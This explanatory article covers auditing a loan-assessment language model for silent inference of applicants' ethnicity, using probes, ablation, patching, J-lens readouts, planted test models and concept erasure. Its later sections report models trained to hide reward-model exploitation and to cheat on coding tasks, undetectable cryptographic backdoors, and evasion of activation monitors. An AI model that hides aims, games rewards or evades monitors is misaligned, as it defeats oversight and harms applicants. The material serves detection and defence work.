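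The results without filler avoid this difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time without writing out any steps. A person using the school method would need 16 single-digit multiplications, plus much carrying and adding. The model may use a quite different method, but none of its calculation appears in the output.

### How many steps can stay unwritten

Researchers who favour monitoring written reasoning rightly reply that a model can do a lot of work without writing anything down, but has to write something to carry out a long series of steps that each need the result of the one before.

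If a model works out an intermediate result in layer 10, only layers 11 and above can use it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, trace the formal version of this limit to a 2023 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal. Under this limit, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve certain step-by-step problems once the input is long enough. Writing a result down gets around the limit, because the model reads the new token from the first layer onwards and can use every layer again. Filler carries no result, so it only gives the model more places to work in parallel.

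If a task is too long for a model to do silently, the written reasoning must contain at least part of the real computation. A 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues supports this, finding that models struggle to evade monitors when they need written reasoning to complete a task. *Biases in the Blind Spot* adds, however, that even necessary reasoning may omit some of what influenced the answer.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many dependent steps models can manage silently. They described a network of points in which several paths of equal length lead outwards from a centre. They then named the end of one path and asked for its first point. The connections were listed individually and all the paths looked alike, so the model had to follow the right one step by step. The greatest depths were:

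| Model and conditions | Steps |
|---|---|
| Small model trained only on this task | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, given further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown solved examples | 7 |
| Best result on paths longer than those in training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20 |

The longest path Xu and colleagues tested had a length of 20, and models that wrote out the steps learned to solve it after only 20 rounds of training. The criterion for models that did not write out the steps was lenient, because a depth counted as reached if a model did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of paths. Larger models did much better with many paths than with long ones.

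These depths are not fixed limits of the architecture. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models learned to take at least 15 steps silently because their training included both short and long problems. They think the main difficulty is discovering a method when the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. Ashuach and colleagues report that a trained model's decisions followed a multi-step rule that its written reasoning did not show.

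The lender's problem requires far fewer steps. Linking a surname to an ethnic group takes about as much work as linking Dallas to Texas. A less direct clue might take two steps, from a street to a neighbourhood and from the neighbourhood to the group that mostly lives there. A model can consider the name, the street and the place of birth in parallel, so more clues do not require more steps in sequence. Using the result in the loan decision could take one more step, for a total of about three.

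These signals appear at layers that fit this estimate. In *It's How You Ask*, the gender of a name was easiest to read at layer 5. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's signals as concentrated in the middle layers, so later layers could use them.

The depth limit offers some reassurance to a regulator who fears that a model is working out a long, complicated fraud without writing out the steps. It offers the lender's regulator very little, because a model can infer an applicant's likely ethnicity and use it in the decision well before the last layer.

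## Testing a model's internals for a prohibited inference

The regulator has to examine the activations to find an inference that a model never writes down. It needs the weights, the logged applications and a definition of the prohibited inference. A workable definition for the lender has two conditions. The first is that someone can read the applicant's ethnicity from the activations, and the second is that the assessment depends on that information. If the lender has promised that its model does not encode ethnicity, meeting the first condition is enough to show a breach.

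A full test has six steps:

1. Replay the logged applications and save the activations.
2. Train a probe to read ethnicity from them.
3. Check that the probe is not doing the inferring itself.
4. Change the activations and see whether the decision changes.
5. Run the same test on models that are known to make the inference.
6. Report how many of those known cases the test missed.

The second step requires applicants whose ethnicity the regulator knows, but the lender's form does not ask for ethnicity. The regulator can ask volunteers to state theirs, or it can write artificial applications with names typical of each group, as Tripathy and Buckmann did.

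### Replaying the applications

Replay is the easiest step if the log contains everything needed for an exact repeat. At two bytes each, GPT-OSS 20B's 35 million activations for one application take up 70 megabytes, or 3.5 terabytes for 50,000 applications. Saving the activations for one token per application reduces the total to 7 gigabytes, but the regulator then has to know which token to save.

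A test can miss the inference if it examines the wrong tokens or layers. Ashuach and colleagues trained a model to decide loans by a secret five-step rule. The model completed all five steps while reading the application, before it wrote any reasoning. At the token just before the decision, the result appeared only in the last two layers. A regulator who saved only the activations from the written reasoning would have missed the computation.

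The regulator also has to replay the original text unchanged, because adding a question about ethnicity can cause the inference it is meant to detect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not prominent in its activations. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in its activations at three points in the same passage. If the replayed output differs from the logged one, the regulator should suspect that the replay's text or settings differ from the original's.

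### Training a probe

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

Here the *h*s are activations, and training sets the weights (the *w*s) and *b*. Suppose a layer has only three activations, and training sets the weights to 0.8, −0.4 and 1.0, and *b* to −1. For an applicant whose activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the total is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives an 82% probability that the applicant belongs to the group. For another applicant, whose activations are 0.5, 1 and 0.2, the total is −0.8 and the probability is 31%.

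Real layers have thousands of activations, so a probe can easily memorise its training examples. With 2,880 activations and 1,000 applicants, a probe of this kind can almost always separate the applicants into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. The regulator can detect memorisation by testing the probe on names outside the training data, where a probe that has only memorised names will do no better than guessing.

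### Checking that the probe is not doing the inferring

Even a probe that works on new names may have learned by itself which names belong to which group. The probe could then succeed as long as the model's activations contained the name, as they must in any model that reads it.

One check is a *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The regulator assigns every surname to group A or group B by flipping a coin, and trains the same kind of probe to recover these meaningless groups. It then tests the probe on new applications with the same surnames. The model cannot have inferred the coin flips, so any success must come from the probe memorising names. Suppose two probes score as follows:

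| Probe | Ethnic groups | Coin-flip groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 94% | 90% | 4 points |
| Simple weighted sum | 91% | 58% | 33 points |

The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it can learn almost any grouping of names, so its 94% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The simple probe's result is better evidence because that probe can memorise much less.

A second check is to train a classifier on the text of the applications, without the model. If the classifier reaches 90% accuracy and the probe reaches 91%, the probe's accuracy does not show that the model added anything to what the text already reveals. The two accuracies will often be close when the applications include names, because names are so informative. A close result also does not rule out the prohibited inference, since the model may have made it from those names.

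Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this problem by training their probes on explicit statements of race and testing them on names alone. A text classifier trained on the same statements could not learn which surnames go with which group, so the link between name and race has to come from the model. For the lender, this is probably the most convincing probe test available, but it does not show that the model uses race in its decisions.

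### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a decision depends on an activation, the regulator can change the activation and let the run continue. Network A adds *h*₁ (based on income and the loan) to 0 times *h*₂ (the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group) and approves the loan if the total is positive. Another network, C, is the same but multiplies *h*₂ by −30,000. For an applicant with *h*₁ = 20,000 and *h*₂ = 0.9, network A gives 20,000 and approves the loan. Network C gives 20,000 − 27,000 = −7,000 and refuses it.

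*Ablation* removes the information from the activations. If the regulator sets *h*₂ to 0, network A still gives 20,000, but network C's output changes to 20,000 and it approves the loan. A probe could read *h*₂ equally well in both networks, but only network C's decision depends on it. A value of 0 means that the applicant certainly does not belong to the group, so it is usually better to insert a more neutral value, the average over all applicants. If the average is 0.2, network C gives 14,000 and still approves the loan.

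*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. The regulator runs network C on a second application that differs only in the name, and gets *h*₂ = 0.1. Copying this value into the first run changes the total to 20,000 − 3,000 = 17,000 and the refusal to an approval. Since *h*₂ is the only number the regulator changed, it must have caused the refusal.

In a real model, ethnicity is more likely to correspond to a direction across many activations than to a single number. If *v* is that direction, with length 1, ablation replaces the activations *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, which removes the part along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. For *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the product *h* · *v* is 2.6, and the new activations are (1.44, −1.08).

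Patching can show where in a model a hidden rule operates. In Ashuach and colleagues' loan task, the secret rule was to approve a loan only if it replaced one the bank already held. To find out who held the old loan, the model had to follow it through five sales listed in a credit report. The researchers took pairs of reports that differed in one sale and copied the activations for that line from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Patching the first sale changed decisions only up to layer 14, and patching the fifth changed them only up to layer 23, so the model was following the sales in order. Patching the written reasoning never changed the decision. Another model that read the applications and full outputs flagged 1.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 1.2% for a control model with no secret rule.

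### How interventions mislead

Almost any damage to a model's activations can change its answers, so the regulator has to compare each ablation with a similar one that should not matter. Singh and colleagues suppressed the steps that seemed most important to a model's answer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from suppressing other steps at matched positions. The two losses differed in 70 cases. Suppressing the supposedly important steps reduced accuracy more in 33 of these and less in 37. Chance would produce about the same split, so the method had not found the steps that mattered.

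Information that is easy to read from a model's activations may also have little effect on its answers. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models that feed some of their activations back in as input instead of writing out reasoning steps. A simple linear map recovered much of the content of the corresponding written steps from these activations. But removing all of them changed only 10.7% of the answers, and copying them from one problem into another changed 2.5%. Chang and colleagues describe the activations as faithful encodings of the reasoning that guide the answer, which seems too strong given that most answers stayed the same without them.

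A model may also restore information that the regulator removes. If the regulator ablates ethnicity in layer 10, for example, layer 15 may compute it again from the applicant's name, which is still in the text. The decision would then stay the same even though it depends on ethnicity. To detect this, the regulator can run the probe on later layers after the ablation. If the probe can detect ethnicity there, the ablation has to cover those layers as well.

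Gurnee and colleagues found that this kind of recovery can make an experiment hard to interpret. They built probes for the unspoken middle step in 90 two-step questions, such as the country in a question that describes it without naming it. They split each probe's direction into two parts. The first part, a combination of 25 directions linked to words the model might say, accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance. Replacing this part with the one for another country changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Replacing the second part did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers stopped the model from converting the change back into the word-linked form. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little direct effect on the answer.

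### Readouts that do not need a named attribute

A probe can only find what the regulator trained it to find. If the model infers religion instead of ethnicity, an ethnicity probe may miss it. Several methods are designed to list what the activations contain without a target chosen in advance.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. These features are similar to the ones Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Someone still has to work out what each feature means. The method may be no better than an ordinary probe for detecting a known attribute. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on many classification tasks in 2025 and found that sparse autoencoders were not consistently better.

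The *logit lens* requires less work. It takes the model's final step, which converts activations into a score for every possible token, and applies it to the activations of an earlier layer. This works well on layers near the end of the model but often produces nonsense on earlier ones, because they represent information differently.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in each activation affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 ordinary texts to get a table of numbers, *J*ℓ. They then compute

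scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*)),

where *h* is the layer's activations, norm rescales them, *W* is the model's own conversion into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general readiness to mention a concept from its role in one particular sentence.

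In one example, the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

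The lender's regulator could use the method on Gemma, since Gurnee and colleagues have published their code. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reports a small trial on a 34-layer version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. For a similar sentence about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26. This is a single example, but it suggests the method works outside Anthropic's models.

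### What the J-lens misses

Two experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show why a list of words is not enough. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages without being told their language. In the second, it read eleven passages with lines of a certain length. For each task, the researchers checked whether the language or the length appeared in the J-lens, then swapped it for another:

| Task | Appears in the J-lens | Swap changes the output |
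|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author who wrote in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage in the same language | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| State the line's length | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text and break the line in the right place | No | No |

A regulator who relied on the readout alone would get false alarms in the third and fourth rows, where the language appeared in the readout but the output did not depend on that representation. The last row is more worrying because the model must have tracked the line's length to break it correctly, yet no number appeared in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine computations can bypass the representations that the J-lens reads.

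A loan decision may well be routine in this sense. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token took away most of Sonnet 4.5's ability to answer two-step questions, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Choosing between "approve" and "deny" looks more like these last two tasks, so a model could learn to treat certain surnames unfavourably without the name of an ethnic group appearing in the J-lens.

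The method is also limited to concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. Many ethnic groups have names that span several tokens, and a word such as "Black" could refer to a colour. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some make no sense even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens useful for flagging transcripts for review, but do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring a model.

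### Testing the test on known cases

Researchers can learn how often a test misses an inference only by running it on models that are known to make one. They create such models on purpose and call them *model organisms*. Ashuach and colleagues' loan model could serve as one, since its decisions followed the secret rule in all 252 test applications.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two models. Developers had trained the first to exploit known biases in the systems that score AI answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim from users. When applied at the start of the model's answers, the J-lens listed "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt tested, including unrelated ones such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared when they applied the J-lens to a similar model without the hidden aim, or when they applied the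 logit lens to the model with it.

The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent in the J-lens at the start of its answers, but almost absent in a normal model. The J-lens showed no sign of cheating on other kinds of request, so a regulator who tested such a model only on general questions would have missed it.

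The signal was already strong in an earlier version of this model, which had read documents about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for cheating. The J-lens may therefore have partly detected what the model had read about, not just what it was disposed to do. To tell the two apart, the regulator should also test a model that has read about the prohibited behaviour but does not engage in it.

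In the lender's case, the regulator could make several copies of Gemma and train each to score one ethnic group lower based on a different cue, such as surnames, streets or places of birth. It should mix these with copies that received harmless training and give them all to testers without saying which are which. Otherwise, the testers may keep adjusting their methods until they find what they expect.

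### What zero detections would mean

Suppose the testers examine 200 planted cases and miss 12, a miss rate of 6%. With only 200 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. The regulator then applies the same test to 50,000 real loan files and finds nothing.

If real cases are as easy to find as planted ones, and the test misses each one independently, this is a strong result. The chance of missing one real case would be 6%, and the chance of missing two would be 0.06², or 0.36%. The regulator could be more than 99% confident that the model made the inference in at most one of the 50,000 files. For future files of the same kind, it could calculate an upper limit on the rate. Finding nothing in *n* files gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate of detectable cases, and dividing by the detection rate allows for the misses:

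3/(50,000 × 0.94) = 0.0064%, or about 6 in 100,000.

But the misses are very unlikely to be independent, because the same weights process every file. If Gemma infers ethnicity from surnames in a way that the test cannot detect, the test will miss it in all 50,000 files. Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model makes the inference, and a 5% chance that the test is blind to it if so. After finding nothing, the probability that the model makes the inference falls to

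(0.5 × 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) = 4.8%.

The risk that the test has a blind spot would be about the same after 500 files. Testing more files helps find rare inferences, but to reduce this risk the regulator needs more kinds of planted case or a different method.

Zero detections could also mean that the test's threshold was too high. A test that wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless files should produce about 50 false alarms in 50,000 files. If it produces none, its threshold is very high, and the regulator should check that it used the same threshold to catch the 188 planted cases. If a probe finds no trace of ethnicity in Gemma on files that contain names, the probe is probably faulty, because Tripathy and Buckmann found differences linked to race in nearly all of Gemma's layers.

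### Why planted cases may be easier to find

The way researchers plant a behaviour can make it unusually easy to detect. While training their loan model, Ashuach and colleagues attached a small linear readout to its last layer and rewarded the model when this readout could recover each step of the hidden rule. Without this help, the model did no better than chance. The reward pushed the model to store each step in a form that a linear probe can read. A lender's model that learned a similar rule by itself would not have been trained to store the steps this way.

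In a second task, a model learned to insert a security flaw into computer code by following a hidden rule. The same readout could recover every step from the last few tokens of the prompt, but patching showed that the model took its answer from a different line. A test that looked only for readable steps would count this as a success, even though the model did not use the copy that the test found.

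Testers also know what behaviour they planted. Gurnee and colleagues looked for words such as "fake" and "reward" because they knew what the models had been trained to do. A regulator examining an unfamiliar model has to guess which words matter. Planted behaviour also tends to be strong and consistent, whereas ethnicity may be one weak influence among dozens in a real model's decisions. The regulator can partly correct for this difference in strength by planting weaker effects, down to a difference of one or two percentage points in approvals, and reporting the miss rate for each strength.

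### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Such tests also have a theoretical limit. A *backdoor* is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, published in 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can sometimes hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Their two main constructions assume different kinds of access to the model.

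The first method works with any classifier, but it evades only testers who are limited to submitting inputs and seeing outputs. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, and the model changes its answer if the signature is valid. Anyone with the private key can adjust an application slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and nobody else can feasibly find one. A tester who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

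The second construction is undetectable even to testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose last layer is the only one trained. The trainer follows the normal procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern in it. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is believed to be as hard as certain problems that modern cryptography relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar result for a basic network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They did not prove either result for language models trained in the usual way.

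Later work has extended both the attack and the defence. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic trigger into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wrote the trigger into the weights by hand, so the paper does not show that ordinary training could produce one. In the same year, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone with full access to the weights if the trainer first scrambles the network with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation. Goldwasser and other colleagues proved in 2024 that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Their method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as one close to a linear function, and loan decisions are unlikely to do so.

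These results matter less to the lender than they may seem to, because they concern a model that behaves normally until it receives a secret signal. The inference promise is about ordinary applications, and a surname does not contain the valid digital signature that serves as the signal. But a dishonest broker who knew the private key could mark some applicants by changing the pence in their stated income, and the model would refuse them. No test on unmarked applications would reveal this. The lender can reduce the risk by using a public model from a developer with no stake in its decisions, as it does with Gemma, and by letting the regulator check that nobody has changed the weights.

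### Proving that a probe ran

So far, the regulator has had to replay applications and read them. It could instead require the hosting company to run an agreed probe during every assessment and prove that it did so. For a zero-knowledge proof, the statement about the model run would get one more clause:

*The committed probe, applied to the activations of layer 20 in this run, gives a score below 0.9.*

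The probe would add very little work. A weighted sum over one layer takes about two million multiplications for a 500-token application, compared with about six trillion for Gemma to process it. Almost all the work would be in proving the model run. The regulator would learn that each logged run passed the test, without seeing the applicant's name, the activations or the weights.

Attestation would take fewer resources. The approved software in the trusted execution environment could run the probe and include the score in the receipt for each assessment. This could also keep the probe secret from the company, as Schnabl and colleagues' system does for an auditor's test questions. Secrecy is useful because developers can train models to defeat monitors that read their activations. A company that sees many scores could still work out what the probe responds to, so the software should send the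 scores only to the regulator.

In either case, the proof would show that the probe ran and what it returned. A probe that misses 6% of planted cases would still miss them, and it would miss the same kinds of cases in every run. The regulator gains coverage, because the company can no longer choose which runs to test or swap the probe for a weaker one.

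## Removing what the inference would need

Even a good test of a model's activations can miss an inference. The lender could instead try to prevent the inference by removing something it depends on.

### Taking ethnicity out of the input

The strongest guarantee comes from a theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*. Let *A* be the applicant's ethnicity, *X* the application, *W* the model's weights, and *Y* anything the model computes from *X* and *W*, including its activations. Then

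I(*A*; *Y*) ≤ I(*A*; *X*, *W*).

Here I stands for *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much information one variable gives about another. Processing can lose information about *A* but cannot add any. If the application and the weights contain no information about an applicant's ethnicity, no activation can either, however large the model is.

The formula includes the weights because a model may have learned facts about a particular applicant, such as a well-known politician. For most applicants, the weights contain only general associations, such as which surnames are common in which group. These associations don't help the inference unless the application contains a surname or some other clue.

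With the ethnicity field deleted, a postcode can still be such a clue. Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to a certain group, and 150 of these share a postcode with 100 other applicants:

| | In the group | Not in the group | Share in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| This postcode | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| Everywhere else | 50 | 700 | 6.7% |

Without the postcode, a model could only assign each applicant a 20% chance of belonging to the group. The postcode raises this to 60% for the 250 people who live in that postcode and lowers it to 6.7% for everyone else. This removes 0.21 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether an applicant belongs. A model that reads only the postcode cannot remove more than that on average, but one that also reads the applicant's name and employer can.

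A *proxy* is information that reveals an attribute indirectly, and free text contains many. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, with no names and with English as the only language listed. The résumés differed only in a closing section on interests and community activities, which hinted at one of five backgrounds or at none. Nine open models, asked to name the applicant's background, gave the intended answer 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the hints were explicit. With the faintest hints, the best model got 69% right and the worst 8.6%.

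The models could answer that they were unable to tell, but the question prompted them to guess. In a separate test, the same models scored the résumés for suitability, and any common effect of background was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

Since free text cannot be cleaned reliably, the lender should let through only a short list of numeric fields, such as income, debts, deposit and property value. Attested code can do the filtering. It should be a simple program that copies fields from a form, because a language model that summarised the application would have to read the applicant's name first.

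The regulator then has to measure how much the remaining fields reveal, which requires knowing some applicants' ethnicity. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lending platform, inferred applicants' demographics from their names, as regulators usually do, because the law prohibits lenders there from collecting such data. An audit like this would break the lender's promise unless the promise included an exception for audits.

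### What removing proxies costs

A postcode also helps a lender value a house or estimate flood risk, so a lender that removes it because it is a proxy loses that information too.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose 90% of applicants outside the group would repay their loans, but only 70% of those inside it. The lender wants a score that treats equally reliable people equally, so the average score should be *r* for everyone who would repay and *d* for everyone who would not, whatever their group. If the data reveal nothing at all about group membership, the average score must also be the same in both groups:

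0.9*r* + 0.1*d* = 0.7*r* + 0.3*d*.

This holds only if *r* = *d*, in which case the score can't distinguish the two kinds of applicant. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. If an attribute is associated with the outcome and the data are independent of the attribute, any score that still predicts the outcome must differ between the groups even among people with the same outcome. So a lender that removes every trace of ethnicity from its data may score equally reliable applicants from two groups differently.

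The lender can avoid this conflict by removing less, such as by keeping income even though it correlates with ethnicity. But then the data-processing inequality no longer rules out the inference and only limits how accurate it can be.

### Erasing ethnicity from the activations

If the model has to read the full application, the lender can try to remove ethnicity from the model's activations, a method called *concept erasure*. A linear probe predicts ethnicity from a weighted sum of the activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations.

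One direction of the proof uses the fact that a linear reader's average score for a group equals its score for that group's average activations. If two groups have the same average activations, the reader's average scores for them are also the same. Under the smooth measures of error normally used to train such probes, the reader then can't do better than giving every example the same score.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It replaces the activations *h* with

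*h* − *S*⁻¹*PS*(*h* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average over everybody. *S* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions in which the group averages differ, and *S*⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, this removes a single direction.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear functions of the activations, which can still reveal group membership. Suppose one activation is either −1 or 1, equally often, for members of the group, and 0 for everyone else. The average is 0 for both members and nonmembers, so LEACE changes nothing. But squaring the activation gives 1 for every member and 0 for everyone else. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they could use the information that LEACE leaves behind.

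He and colleagues measured how much information about an attribute remains after LEACE erases it. They used activations from four image models that had processed photographs of faces, and erased one attribute at a time. They then trained new probes to recover the erased attribute and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 depending on the model, and nonlinear probes between 0.863 and 0.903. A linear probe trained and tested on the same data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem behind LEACE requires, so that check would not show a regulator whether other probes can still recover the attribute.

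Erasure can also reduce performance on the intended task. In another test, He et al. used chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. LEACE lowered a linear reader's score for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that removed only the differences among patients with the same diagnosis kept the score at 0.865 and hid the tube about equally well from the best attackers. These were image models, so the figures may differ for text.

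Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on text by removing gender from a language model's activations for short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that used the activations to predict people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

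They also erased a concept from every layer of a model in turn, since later layers might otherwise restore it. Erasing information about parts of speech from a model with seven billion weights raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. Ethnicity is relevant to far fewer sentences than grammar is, so erasing it should raise the error less.

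### Erasing it from nonlinear readers

Belrose and colleagues suspected that it is generally impossible to hide a concept from all nonlinear readers without damaging the rest of the activations. Two later papers come closer to doing so than they expected. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that the best earlier methods left nonlinear readers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Its own method, Obliviator, transforms the activations in many small steps until the nonlinear readers tested do no better than guessing. How much useful information survives depends on the model and the data, and a stronger reader than those tested might still recover the concept.

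*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives a theorem about removing an attribute from a model's activations that holds against any method of recovering it. One network is trained to compress the activations into a code, and a second to rebuild the activations from the code and the attribute. If the code is independent of the attribute and the rebuilding is perfect, the code contains everything in the activations except the attribute. The theorem does not guarantee that training will meet these conditions. It also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false in lending because ethnicity correlates with postcode and often with income.

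Both methods edit a finished summary of a text before a separate classifier uses it. The lender could have Gemma turn each application into a list of numbers, then erase ethnicity from the list and let a small classifier decide. But Gemma reads the applicant's name before the erasure and may have inferred ethnicity from it. This design protects the decision from that inference, but it doesn't ensure that the lender keeps its promise not to infer ethnicity.

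### An edit tested on hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited models' activations while the models decided whether to offer job applicants an interview. They used real résumés from the information technology sector and changed the names to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

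When Karvonen and Marks used a simple prompt, these instructions kept the gap in interview rates below 2% in all four open models they tested. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Removing the names was not enough to prevent this. Models favoured an anonymous résumé that mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college over one that mentioned a mostly White college of similar standing.

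For their edit, Karvonen and Marks took the average activations for each of two groups and found the direction *u* between them. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *b* is the midpoint. If the two groups average 6 and 2 along *u*, then *b* is 4, and every applicant gets a 4. Karvonen and Marks did this at every token and in every layer, for race and gender at once. They found the directions using a set of artificial examples, so the real résumés were a fair test of whether the edit carries over.

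The edit reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all of them. It also worked on the college résumés, which is the best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college. The cost, measured on a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, varied by model:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
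| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The lender's model, Gemma-3 12B, lost the most.

The lender may not be able to reuse directions found in other settings. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found a set of directions for race in a university admissions task and applied it to a hiring task. This reduced the paper's measure of bias by 63% in a Gemma model but had little effect in a Llama model. The paper concludes that such directions are specific to the task, so the lender would have to find and test its own.

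Later audits agree on the direction of the bias but not on its size. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications. Every model released since 2024 showed either no racial gap or a gap of at most 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting too, even when instructed to be fair, and that they inferred gender mainly from the name.

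Karvonen and Marks's edit is meant to stop race from influencing the decision. They do not claim that it removes the concept of race, and a nonlinear probe might still find race in the edited activations. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which reused some of their résumés, found that internal signals influencing hiring differed between groups even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. The edit could therefore help the lender promise that ethnicity has almost no effect on its assessments, but not that the model never infers ethnicity.

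### Taking the knowledge out of the model

Inferring ethnicity from a surname requires knowing which surnames are associated with which ethnic groups. A developer can try to keep such knowledge out of a model in two ways. *Data filtering* removes documents on a subject before training, so the model can't learn about the subject from those documents. *Unlearning* is extra training that makes an already trained model fail at questions on the subject.

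Filtering is more reliable than unlearning, which may only suppress the knowledge. Researchers test an unlearned model by training it a little more to see whether the knowledge returns, and it often does. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Anyone can retrain these models, so safeguards that a little training can undo offer little protection.

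An experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann gives an idea of how little training might bring back unlearned knowledge. Gemma had treated Black and White applicants alike, but they made it consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 added numbers in a single layer. The model has two million times as many weights. It had not been through unlearning, so the experiment does not directly test whether unlearned knowledge returns. But it suggests that fair behaviour can depend on suppression that is easy to undo. They also cite earlier work in which training on a few examples removed a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident.

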